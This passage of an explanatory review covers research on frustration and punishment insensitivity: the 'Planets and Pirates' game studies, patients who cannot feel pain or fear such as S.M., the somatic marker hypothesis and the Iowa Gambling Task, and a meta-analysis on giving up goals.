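To find the turning point, researchers need to track frustration and effort in the same animal. Rats hold a lever down for longer when a reward fails to arrive or becomes harder to earn. Rats whose reward is cut from four pellets to one also hold it longer than rats that have always earned one. Green and colleagues propose using the length of these presses as a measure of frustration, alongside measures of how hard the rats will work. Experimenters can track press length moment by moment, but it doesn't directly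 show what a rat feels.

### Who reports more frustration

The same obstacle frustrates some people more than others. In *Negative emotionality and behavioral inhibition are associated with subjective frustration*, Yazdi, Celorio-Mancera and Lundström (2026) told 145 adults that they were testing a navigation app. The participants had to type addresses within 30 seconds on an alphabetical keyboard that malfunctioned, and the feedback was slow or unclear. Afterwards they rated their frustration from 1 to 7 and filled in personality questionnaires. The average frustration rating was 5.4.

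People who are prone to negative emotions reported more frustration. Each extra point on a five-point scale of negative emotionality was associated with about 0.4 more points of frustration, and each extra point on a four-point scale of behavioural inhibition with about 0.8 more. Impulse control, self-esteem and emotional intelligence had no clear independent associations with frustration. The model that included behavioural inhibition explained 24% of the variation in frustration. About half of that came from the inhibition and reward sensitivity measures in the behavioural inhibition questionnaire.

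Because participants answered the personality questions after the task, their annoyance may have influenced the answers. They rated their frustration only once, so the study can't rule out that some were already frustrated when they arrived. About two-thirds were women, and the average age was 28. The inhibition scale reflects the older version of Gray's theory, so it doesn't directly test the revised one. Since the study measured only how frustrated people said they were, it can't show whether people who score high on inhibition give up sooner.

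## Experiments on people who keep choosing punished actions

In the experiments on frustration, people could see what had gone wrong, whether it was a lost bet or a button that had stopped working. By contrast, someone who keeps waking up with a sore knee has to work out which of the previous day's activities caused it. In 2021, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues built a computer game around this problem to explain punishment insensitivity, which means continuing an action despite disliking its consequences.

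### The planets and the pirates

The game, "Planets and Pirates", shows an orange planet and a blue planet side by side. Clicking on either planet starts a two-second countdown, after which the player has a 50% chance of winning 100 points. Each planet has its own countdown, so the best strategy at first is to alternate between them. This phase lasts for two three-minute rounds.

The experimenters then warn them about pirates, without saying what attracts them. Suppose the orange planet is the dangerous one. Clicking it earns points as before, but now has a 20% chance of making a turquoise spaceship appear a second and a half later. After six more seconds, the ship attacks and takes 20% of the player's points. Clicking the blue planet brings a purple ship just as often, but that ship does no harm. About half the time when a ship appears, the player can spend 50 points on a shield, which blocks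 any attack but also stops trade until the ship has gone.

This continues for three more rounds. After each one, players use sliders to rate how much they like or dislike the planets, ships, rewards and attacks, and how often they think one leads to another. The ratings help distinguish between different reasons for the same choices. A player who doesn't mind losing points should rate the attacks as mild, and one who cares mostly about winning should rate the rewards very highly. A player who hasn't found the cause of the attacks should dislike them as much as other players do, but blame the wrong planet or both planets.

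Of the 135 psychology students in the 2021 study, 43 learned to avoid the dangerous planet and 92 kept clicking on both planets about equally. The two groups disliked the attacks equally, and the 92 liked the rewards slightly less than the others did, so neither indifference to loss nor greed explains why they kept clicking on the dangerous planet. Both groups knew which ship attacked, and both clicked less while it was on the screen. But the 92 were much worse at recognising that their own clicks on the dangerous planet brought the ship.

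Their beliefs were consistent, even when they were wrong. A player's estimate of how often a planet led to an attack was close to what her other answers implied:

chance that a click brings an attack = chance that it brings the pirate ship × chance that the ship attacks

The full calculation adds the corresponding product for the other ship. If someone thinks the orange planet brings the pirate ship 20% of the time and that this ship always attacks, she should expect an attack after 20% of her clicks there. If she thinks the blue planet brings the pirate ship equally often, she has no reason to prefer the blue planet.

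In the joystick experiments on pain, people knew which movement would hurt, and some chose it for the lottery tickets. Most of the 92 students, by contrast, did not connect their losses with clicking on the orange planet, so they kept clicking on it even though they disliked the losses.

### Telling players the cause

If a mistaken belief keeps people clicking, correcting it should stop them. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three experiments that added a sixth round. Just before that round, players read which planet had been attracting the pirate ships "that have been stealing your points!" and which had attracted only friendly ones. They had to answer questions about this message correctly before continuing.

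A computer program then sorted the players by what they did before and after the message. It found three groups in each experiment, and again in a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues that used the same game.

| Experiment | Chance that a click brings a ship | Points lost in an attack | Players | Learned from experience | Stopped once told | Continued even then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, varying the delay | 20% | 20% | 167 | 34 | 92 | 41 |
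| 2023, varying the chance | 10%, 20% or 40% | 20% | 143 | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 2023, equal average cost | 10% or 40% | 40% or 10% | 94 | 33 | 39 | 22 |
| 2025, 24 countries | 10% or 40% | 40% or 10% | 267 | 70 | 126 | 71 |

The researchers call the groups "sensitive", "unaware" and "compulsive", using "compulsive" to mean only that a player persisted, whatever the reason. In every experiment, most players failed to learn from experience, and most of those who failed changed their behaviour once they knew what caused the punishment.

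As in 2021, the groups valued points and disliked attacks to a similar degree. Before the message, sensitive players correctly blamed the dangerous planet, while the others did not. After the message, unaware players corrected their beliefs, came to dislike the dangerous planet, and avoided it about as well as the sensitive players. This is better evidence than the 2021 correlation that beliefs matter, because the experimenters changed what people knew without changing the punishment. But every player saw the message, so no comparison group played a sixth round without it. Some players might have worked out which planet was dangerous by themselves during that three-minute round, though the unaware group had shown no sign of doing so in the previous nine minutes.

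Compulsive players corrected their beliefs less than unaware players did, and some continued to blame the safe planet. But many kept clicking on the other planet even after they came to believe it was dangerous and rated it lower, so a wrong belief can't explain why they persisted.

One experiment varied the delay between the click and the ship's arrival, using 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds. The delay made no detectable difference, even though it could have made the cause much harder to find. Players clicked about 47 times a minute, so they would often have clicked on something else by the time a delayed ship arrived. Longer delays could still matter, such as the night that may pass between a run and a sore knee.

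### Rare and frequent punishment

Players avoided the dangerous planet more when clicking on it brought the ship 40% of the time than when the chance was 20% or 10%, and fewer of them ended up in the compulsive group. Larger average losses may explain this difference. Each attack took 20% of a player's points, so players lost an average of 8% of their points per click when the chance was 40%, but only 2% when it was 10%.

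The third experiment of 2023 removed this difference by making the rarer attack more severe. If the player does not use a shield, the average cost of a click that can bring a ship is:

Rare and severe: 10% chance × 40% of the balance = 4% of the balance

Frequent and mild: 40% chance × 10% of the balance = 4% of the balance

For a player with 5,000 points, the first schedule has a 10% chance of taking 2,000 points and the second has a 40% chance of taking 500, so the average loss is 200 points under both. The click also has a 50% chance of earning 100 points, or 50 on average, so the player loses an average of 150 points per click under either schedule.

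Players still avoided the dangerous planet less when the punishment was rare and severe, and they were more likely to end up in the compulsive group. If anything, the rare attacks should have deterred them slightly more, because in a typical run of ten clicks, one severe attack leaves a player with 60% of her balance, while four mild ones leave her with about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Rare punishment gives people less to learn from. If each click on the dangerous planet has a 10% chance of bringing the pirate ship, a player has a 35% chance of clicking ten times without seeing it, compared with 0.6% if each click has a 40% chance. When punishment is rare, a player can easily go a long time without seeing the ship and conclude that the planet is harmless.

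Why rare punishment should also make the message less effective is less obvious, since the message names the cause. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that players may dismiss information that contradicts what they already believe. They also point out that carrying on could look fairly successful. Among players whose clicks had a 20% chance of bringing a ship, those who later proved compulsive gained an average of 272 points in the last round before the message, while the unaware players lost an average of 315. Players who are still gaining points may not notice how many more they could have gained by staying with the safe planet. But this difference in points explained only about 5% of the variation in which group players ended up in.

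The scoring may contribute to the illusion. Each attack takes a percentage of a player's points, so players with few points lose little. A click on the dangerous planet wins 50 points and loses an average of 4% of the player's total. A player with 1,000 points therefore loses 40 per click on average and still comes out 10 ahead. The average loss exceeds the win only when a player has more than 1,250 points. The players who stuck to the safe planet earned the most, but someone who had already lost heavily would see less immediate harm in continuing to click on the dangerous one.

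If people ignore the message because they have already settled on a wrong belief, telling them earlier should help. *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent* tested this with 195 people, telling some the cause before they had experienced any punishment and others only afterwards. Early information helped people avoid the punished action when the chance of punishment was 40%, but did relatively little when it was 10%. Commitment to an earlier belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, because people told in advance had no experience of punishment from which to form one. The researchers concluded that these people understood the task but failed to use what they knew when choosing. Alternatively, the warning may have seemed unimportant because nine clicks out of ten were harmless.

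### Older players, other countries and a second test

The players in these experiments were mostly young Australian psychology students, so it was unclear whether other people would behave the same way. Zeng and colleagues recruited 267 people aged 18 to 63 in 24 countries, paid them by the hour, and promised £10 extra to the highest-scoring 10%. They again compared rare, severe attacks with frequent, mild ones, and the frequent ones again restrained people more.

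If compulsive players were clicking out of habit, they should have been unaware of what they were doing or have known that it was a bad strategy. To test this, the experimenters asked all players after each round how they had divided their clicks between the planets and what division would have earned the most points. In all three groups, both answers were close to how the players had actually divided their clicks. Compulsive players thought their strategy was a good one, so they do not seem to have known better but been unable to stop.

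Zeng and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure occurs in turning beliefs into intentions. After reading the message, compulsive players raised their estimate of how often the dangerous planet led to attacks and liked it less, but did not conclude that they should click on it less. The evidence that habit doesn't explain their clicking is good but not decisive. Players judged the best strategy just after finishing a round, and someone who had been clicking out of habit might have defended those clicks when asked.

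Six months later, 128 of the 267 played again, with the colours and sides shuffled. According to *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, the team's plain-language account of the study, some of the researchers had expected the groups to reflect lasting tendencies, while others thought a player might simply work out the game on one day and not on another. Most players ended up in the same group as before, and their earlier group predicted the new one better than questionnaires on mental flexibility, habits and drinking did. But the prediction was only moderately good, and some people changed groups in each direction. Memory may also have helped, since a player who remembered that one planet attracted pirates would have known what to look for.

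The compulsive group contained more people over 50 than expected by chance. The study was not preregistered and does not explain this, so it is too early to say that punishment deters people less as they get older.

### How real the three groups are

The sorting program used only two numbers for each player, the share of clicks on the dangerous planet in the last round before the message and the share in the round after it. It chose the number of groups that best fitted the data. It did not use players' beliefs or likes, so the finding that the groups differed in their beliefs but not in their dislike of attacks is a real result. The groups' difference in behaviour does not count as a finding, because the program used it to form the groups.

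The same circularity also weakens Zeng and colleagues' inference that the frequency of punishment affects avoidance by changing which group people end up in. Both teams report that frequency made no further difference to avoidance once they took a player's group into account. But a player's group already summarises how much she avoided the planet, so there was little variation left for frequency to explain.

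Before the message, most players in the 2025 study avoided the dangerous planet either strongly or hardly at all. This supports a real division between people who had found the cause and people who had not. The line between unaware and compulsive players is less sharp than the names suggest, because the compulsive players also responded to the message. Afterwards they clicked on the dangerous planet clearly less than half the time, but unlike the others, they did not abandon it.

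Inattention could also have enlarged the compulsive group, since a bored student who ignores the message will keep playing as before. The 2023 experiments excluded nearly half of the students (371 of 775) for failing attention checks or answering questions too quickly or slowly, and some inattentive players probably still passed. But compulsive players clicked as fast as the others before the punishment began, and a similar share of the paid players in 2025 were compulsive, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole group.

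*Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task* (Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues, 2026), from a different, mainly Amsterdam-based team, reports the same three groups. Among the 188 people tested, a player's group had no significant association with alcohol use, obsessive-compulsive behaviour, depression or anxiety. The team advises against treating performance in the game as a sign of mental illness. The Australian studies had also found that scales of impulsivity, anxiety and behavioural inhibition did not predict a player's group. The inhibition result fits poorly with Gray's tradition, which traces differences in sensitivity to punishment to the behavioural inhibition system, though a short questionnaire may measure that system badly.

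### Lost points and electric shocks

Losing points is not painful and probably not frightening. Players used sliders to rate how negatively they felt about an attack, but a person can give a low rating to a bad result in a game without feeling anything close to fear. Players who were in pain or afraid might have searched harder for the cause, or stopped clicking on both planets. These experiments show that people can fail to connect a disliked result with their own action, but not how often this happens when the result is an injury.

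An earlier experiment on rats addresses part of this gap, because it used real shocks. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. They then made one lever also trigger a warning signal followed by a foot shock. Fifteen rats learned to press that lever much less while continuing to press the other. The remaining 33 pressed both levers a little less and never learned to treat them very differently.

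On average, both groups of rats pressed less when the warning signal came on, and to a similar degree. By this measure the 33 were as afraid of the shock as the 15, and the experimenters had raised its strength more for them over the sessions. The 33 pressed less out of fear while the signal lasted, but this fear didn't stop them from pressing the lever that produced the signal. The students who slowed down at the sight of the pirate ship and then went back to the dangerous planet behaved similarly. An experimenter can't explain to a rat which lever leads to the shock, so there is no way to tell whether any of the 33 would have stopped if they had known.

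## Case studies of people without normal pain or fear

The students and rats in the punishment experiments minded being punished, but a few people do not feel pain or fear, because of a rare inherited condition or brain damage. If pain and fear restrain people, those who lack them should come to harm that others avoid. Many do, but most of them also have other abnormalities, so it is hard to know how much of the harm comes from the lack of pain or fear.

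### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can feel touch but have never felt pain. The best-understood form involves a gene called SCN9A, which carries the instructions for NaV1.7, a sodium channel in the membrane of nerve cells. When the channel opens, positively charged sodium flows into the cell and helps start an electrical signal. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat et al., 2024) explains that this channel is found in nociceptors, the nerve cells that carry pain signals to the spinal cord and brain, and in the cells in the nose that detect smells. A person who inherits a faulty copy of the gene from each parent makes no working channels. Burns and broken bones then cause no pain, and many people with this form also cannot smell.

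Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, put two faulty versions of the gene into cells in a dish. Fewer channels than normal reached the cell surface, and in a further test the channels carried no current. Other mutations make the same channel overactive and cause attacks of burning pain, so the channel almost certainly matters for pain. But the faulty gene removes the nociceptive signal as well as the feeling, so we cannot learn from these patients what the feeling adds to the signal.

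Cox and colleagues describe three Bedouin sisters in Israel, aged 15, 5 and 3. All three had scars from burns and cuts, had bitten off the tips of their tongues, and had pulled out their own teeth. They had also broken bones and lost toes with little distress. Swelling revealed a broken shoulder in one girl, and a limp revealed a broken shin in another.

Damage from unfelt injuries adds up over a lifetime. In *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, Peddareddygari, Oberoi and Grewal (2014) describe a woman of 58 who began to have frequent, painless fractures at 15 and later gave birth to two children without pain. When they examined her, her ankles, knees and elbows were deformed. She had Charcot joints, which break down gradually because the person cannot feel the damage. Al-Hroub and colleagues treated a girl who already had a Charcot joint in her ankle at 13.

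Doctors recorded these injuries in detail but rarely recorded what the patient was trying to do at the time. A baby who bites her fingers isn't really pursuing a goal. The closest case to the runner with the bad knee is a British girl, also a patient of Cox and colleagues, who scraped her feet while learning to walk with a push-along toy and showed no distress. A child who felt pain would probably have stopped sooner.

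### Whether rules can replace pain

The British girl first worried her parents at six months, when she was teething and bit her fingers until she injured them. She also bit her tongue until it ulcerated. Teaching and reasoning from adults had stopped her biting her fingers by age five, apparently replacing the pain that stops other children.

A girl who could not feel pain broke a bone in her right foot at the age of four. The foot was red but did not hurt, so doctors mistook the fracture for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. An Italian girl with the same condition bit her tongue, hands and feet at the age of two, and could hold her fingers near a candle flame without discomfort. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* (Marchi, Provitera and colleagues, 2018) reports that she learned to avoid accidents and self-inflicted injuries, did brilliantly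 at school, and lived a fairly normal life with her family's support. She still broke her elbow without feeling it, and had several ear infections that perforated her eardrum.

A rule works best when the harmful action is easy to see and an adult can name it in advance, as with biting fingers or touching flames. A rule can't help a four-year-old notice that she has just broken a bone in her foot. Pain also makes people rest an injured foot and helps them judge when it has healed enough to use, so a child without pain needs someone to check her for injuries. The British girl gets upset when she sees blood, which may alert her to injuries that bleed, but not to others.

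Neither case proves that instruction helped. The children might have improved anyway, since teething ends and children grow more careful with age, and neither case had a comparison child with the same mutation who went without the lessons. Instruction also depends on the child caring about something other than pain. The message in the planets game worked for many players because they already disliked losing points. A girl whose bitten finger doesn't hurt has to care about the scar, or about what her parents think, for instruction to work.

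Instruction does little to protect a baby who lacks normal pain. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an infant who began sucking and biting her lower lip at eight months. Neither taping the lip nor giving her a pacifier stopped her, and by 15 months parts of her lip and tongue were missing.

Her condition came from a different gene, and her intellectual development was delayed. A child who struggles to understand danger may get hurt for that reason alone. Yu and colleagues compiled details of 22 patients with PRDM12 mutations, of whom 19 injured themselves and 5 had delayed development. Mutations in a third gene, NTRK1, often cause intellectual disability. They also stop people from sweating, which leads to dangerous fevers. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self-Injury Complications*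 (Amin, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes the treatment of a five-year-old boy with this form who bit his nails and struck hard or hot objects. He had lost three toes and a thumb.

People with the SCN9A form usually have normal intelligence, as the three sisters did, so their injuries are better evidence of what pain prevents. But doctors are more likely to publish striking cases, and someone who cannot feel pain but has avoided serious injury may never see a specialist.

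### Patients who feel pain but do not mind it

People with pain asymbolia seem to receive pain signals without being troubled by them. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient reacted weakly or not at all when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. They wrote that she never pulled her arm back with any force and "never attempts to avoid the investigator", in a passage quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*. She could tell sharp from dull, and she also injured herself. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, about 30 cases have been reported since then.

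The most influential modern report, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), describes six patients with damage to one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. All six could recognise a stimulus as painful, but they did not withdraw from it and showed either no emotion or an inappropriate one. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and "did not appear concerned about the defect".

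Berthier and colleagues proposed that the damage had cut the connection between the brain areas that register a sensation and the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. If they are right, a person can know that something hurts and still have no motive to pull away, so pain restrains people mainly through its unpleasantness.

However, the six patients also ignored threatening gestures, and five ignored verbal threats. Someone who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still duck a punch. The patients may have lost a more general concern for their own safety, or several abilities at once, a question raised in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*. Philosophers disagree about what these patients' pains lack, and it would help them to know what other impairments the patients had. Some of Berthier's patients had trouble attending to one side of space or had a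 distorted sense of their own body. Schilder and Stengel's patient had sensory aphasia, which makes it hard to understand speech, so it is unclear how well she could answer questions about her pain.

The role of the insula is also in doubt. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the six patients' lesions often spread into neighbouring areas, and that Berthier and colleagues examined them soon after their strokes. No later study has reproduced the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia. Some patients with insula damage need a stronger stimulus to feel pain, while others become more sensitive to it. One patient with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides was still emotionally aware of pain, which is hard to explain if people need an intact insula to mind being hurt.

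*Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if they were in pain but said they felt none. An observer who saw only their movements would have wrongly concluded that they were in pain, just as an observer of a patient with pain asymbolia might wrongly conclude that she felt none.

### S.M., snakes and a haunted house

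Fear normally keeps people away from danger before they feel pain. Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied S.M., a woman without this protection, for decades. Urbach-Wiethe disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides, but her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her when she was 44.

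S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In a pet shop, she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes and rated her fear no higher than 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch a larger snake, although an employee kept telling her the larger ones could bite. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch an animal she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

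At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors who jumped out, and frightened one of them by poking him in the head. Her fear rating stayed at zero. Ten frightening film clips also produced little or no fear, though she enjoyed them and asked for the title of one so she could rent it. She said most people would find the clips scary, so she understood what fear was and when to expect it in others.

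For three months, she also rated 50 emotion words three times a day on a handheld computer. In 156 entries, she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to six: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues emphasise that she felt other basic emotions, such as anger and sadness. But guilt and shame also restrain people, and their absence makes it less certain that fear was all she lacked. The researchers collected no diaries from healthy people for comparison.

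Her fearlessness has put her in danger. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* describes how a man called her over to a park bench at ten one night, pulled her down and held a knife to her throat. She could hear a church choir, and told him he would have to go through God's angels to kill her. He let her go. She walked home without hurrying and returned to the same park the next day. Other people have threatened her with a gun, and she nearly died in an attack at home. Police reports support her account of these events. She remembers feeling upset and angry, but not afraid.

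She also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, where even a cautious person might be attacked. Feinstein and colleagues believe her behaviour contributed to the attacks on her, because she has great difficulty detecting threats and learning to avoid them. Her visit to the pet shop is better evidence of this, since she reached for the snakes despite a clear warning. Without fear to oppose it, her curiosity seems to have determined what she did, as one would expect if an approach-avoidance conflict lost its avoidance side.

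### Panic without an amygdala

Two years later, the same group frightened S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage by having them take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three gasped, tried to tear off their masks and described what they felt as panic, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Only 3 of 12 healthy people panicked.

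The women had shown no fear while waiting for the test, whereas many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts beat faster. The researchers concluded that a danger signal from inside the body can cause fear without the amygdala, but that a person needs the amygdala to become afraid of something she sees or hears. S.M. can therefore feel fear, but she seems to lack the fear that comes early enough to keep her out of danger.

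A British Psychological Society article raises the question of how people who never feel fear would know to call the experience panic. S.M. has some basis for comparison. Before the disease damaged her brain, a large Doberman cornered her, and she remembers that as the only time she was truly scared.

One patient who panics is enough to refute the claim that nobody can panic without an amygdala. The researchers' further suggestion, that the amygdala normally holds panic back, needs many more patients. Six of the 15 people in the test panicked. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would happen to be among those six is:

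(6/15) × (5/14) × (4/13) = about 0.04, or 4%

That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about how the brain works, especially since healthy people's reactions to the gas vary so much.

### Why other patients differ from S.M.

The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps has studied other people with severe amygdala damage, who reported normal fear in diaries like S.M.'s. She told National Geographic that the age at which the damage occurred might explain the difference. She also suspected that S.M., after so many tests, might unconsciously be exaggerating her fearlessness. Feinstein thought this highly unlikely, because his team had never told S.M. that they were interested in fear and she had little insight into her own impairment. However, he accepted that injuries elsewhere in her brain could have made the impairment worse.

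The constructionist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives further reasons for caution in *Patient SM*, an online note to *How Emotions Are Made*. S.M.'s brain is also abnormal in two regions closely connected to the amygdala, one of which is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. She spontaneously says that she is worried, avoids breaking the law because she doesn't want to get into trouble, and is reluctant to see doctors and dentists because they have hurt her badly. Barrett infers that S.M. is afraid in these situations. This follows only if people always fear what they avoid, and S.M. could avoid the dentist simply because she remembers the pain. Under either explanation, past pain still restrains her, although having a knife held to her throat did not keep her out of the park.

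The strongest contrast comes from South Africa, where researchers located 34 people with Urbach-Wiethe disease. In Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026), the psychologist David Terburg recalls that he expected to find fearless people like S.M., but that behavioural tests showed heightened fear and high rates of anxiety. Brain scans showed that the damage was concentrated in the basolateral amygdala, the part that helps rats weigh consequences, and had spared the parts that trigger freezing and flight, which may explain the heightened fear. Several of the women also played a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger with no guarantee of getting any back. Most people hold some back, but these women repeatedly invested generously despite their heightened fear.

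The term "amygdala damage" therefore covers quite different injuries. The twins who moved less cautiously in the predator game had another pattern of damage and behaviour, and a researcher who knew only S.M.'s case would have made the wrong prediction about the South African patients.

### Somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who helped to study S.M., has a broader theory about how feelings guide decisions. He based it on studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes. After surgeons removed a tumour there, a patient Damasio calls Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could reason about hypothetical problems. But he could no longer organise his work. He lost his job and put his savings into a venture that failed. He described these disasters calmly, as if they had happened to someone else.

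According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, people connect a choice with the bodily state that followed it. For example, a woman lends her cousin money, never gets it back and feels sick about it. When he asks again, her stomach tightens before she has thought the request through. This reaction is the somatic marker, and it inclines her to refuse. In Damasio's account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores the connection and reactivates the bodily state. Sometimes the brain simulates the state without changing the body, and the person may not notice it. *Understanding Emotions* (Šimić, Tkalčić et al., 2021) presents Damasio's work as a revision of William James's view that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's body.

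On this theory, Elliot knew what each choice might lead to but had no bodily reaction to steer him away from the bad ones. To test the idea, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues invented the Iowa Gambling Task in the 1990s. Players start with $2,000 in play money and take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing in advance how many they will take. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty.

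| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because each card wins twice as much. Healthy players usually tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B and ran out of money.

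In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and his colleagues measured changes in sweating while ten healthy people and six patients played the card game. They paused the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before taking a card from deck A or B, though they could not yet say that anything was wrong with those decks. By about the 50th card, they had a hunch that those decks were worse. Seven eventually explained how the decks differed, and the other three chose well without being able to.

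None of the six patients sweated before choosing a bad deck. Earlier work had shown that such patients do sweat after they win or lose, so the missing response was specific to anticipation. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, like the compulsive players in the planets game.

### Whether the players already knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) argued that Bechara's questions had been too vague to reveal what healthy players knew, since a player asked what is going on in a game may leave out a suspicion she isn't sure of. Maia and McClelland had healthy people play the same game but asked them to rate each deck, estimate what it paid, and name the one they would choose if they had to stick with a single deck. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices,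 and some knew which decks were better before they acted on it. Their good choices could therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

Bechara and his colleagues replied in 2005 that their theory had never required the signals to be unconscious. They argued that emotion helps people decide, and that knowledge alone is not enough, because some patients understood the decks but still chose badly. This is a fair defence of the wider theory, since Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure sweating. But it means giving up the 1997 paper's most striking claim, that the body steers people towards good choices before they know why. Maia and McClelland's detailed questions every ten cards may also have made their players think harder about the decks.

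A different objection concerns the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first penalty, so players learn to prefer it and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the heavy losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people. In the original game, the patients may therefore have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, which can happen to someone whose bodily signals are normal.

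Another possible explanation for the sweating is that the bad decks have larger wins and losses, so more is at stake. When Ian Tomb and his colleagues changed the payoffs in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing the good decks. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that largely eliminates bodily arousal, also play the original game normally. Damasio can answer that their brains simulate the missing arousal, but that makes the theory much harder to test.

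Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that the somatic marker hypothesis was plausible but needed better support. A later review by Helen Steingroever and her colleagues (2013) found that healthy people often prefer deck B, which has a large penalty once in every ten cards. Rare, severe losses also deterred players less in the planets game. A patient who keeps choosing deck B may therefore have nothing wrong with his somatic markers.

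## Giving up, holding back and pushing on in everyday life

Patients like S.M. and Elliot are rare, and most people who drop out of a degree or stop running can feel pain and fear normally. Researchers mostly use questionnaires, sometimes repeated over months or years, to find out whether bad feelings come before people give up. The goals in these studies matter more to people than tokens or lottery tickets, but the researchers don't assign the feelings at random, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

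### Which feelings predict giving up

In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2026) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of people who ran into difficulty with a goal. If bad feelings make people give up, those who feel worse should disengage more often. On average they did not, and pleasant feelings made no difference either. Personality traits, both helpful ones such as grit and harmful ones, also failed to predict disengagement. Some other experiences did predict it:

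| Predictor | Correlation with disengagement | Results combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback about whether the goal was suitable | 0.45 | 3 | 837 |
| Seeing the situation as a threat | 0.42 | 3 | 1,342 |
| Being torn between continuing and quitting | 0.36 | 7 | 3,128 |
| Pleasant feelings | 0.00 (not significant) | 14 | 2,980 |
| Unpleasant feelings | −0.10 (not significant) | 17 | 1,465 |
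| General negative feedback | −0.66 | 2 | 597 |

The division between feelings and other predictors depends partly on how researchers classify them. Seeing a situation as a threat is usually part of fear, but Riddell and colleagues counted it as a thought about the goal. They acknowledge that other researchers might have sorted the predictors differently.

An average near zero could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. If bad feelings make some people quit and others try harder, as Carver and Scheier expect, a sample containing both might show no correlation. The results for unpleasant feelings did vary widely between studies, which fits this explanation, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Riddell and colleagues suggest that bad feelings may work indirectly, by prompting people to weigh the pros and cons of continuing.

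Another problem is that about two-thirds of the results on disengagement came from the Goal Adjustment Scale, which asks people how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. One item is "It's easy for me to reduce my effort towards the goal". A woman who is miserable and leaves her degree after a year of trying to save it would get a low score because she found it hard to let go. Someone with a high score may not have given up anything for years. The scale measures people's ability to let go, so it can't show whether they felt bad before they abandoned a particular goal.

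Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. When Riddell and colleagues analysed these alone, only the broad group of obstacles and doubts about a goal still predicted disengagement, with a correlation of 0.16.

People who gave up goals more readily reported less stress (−0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14), but not greater wellbeing. The link with less distress remained in the experiments and longitudinal studies (−0.12). Taking up a new goal was linked to both less distress and greater wellbeing, and people with more positive feelings were more likely to do it (0.37). Positive feelings may therefore help people take up new goals but not give up old ones. Riddell and colleagues rate the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate, partly because studies with null results may have gone unpublished.

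### Torn between continuing and quitting

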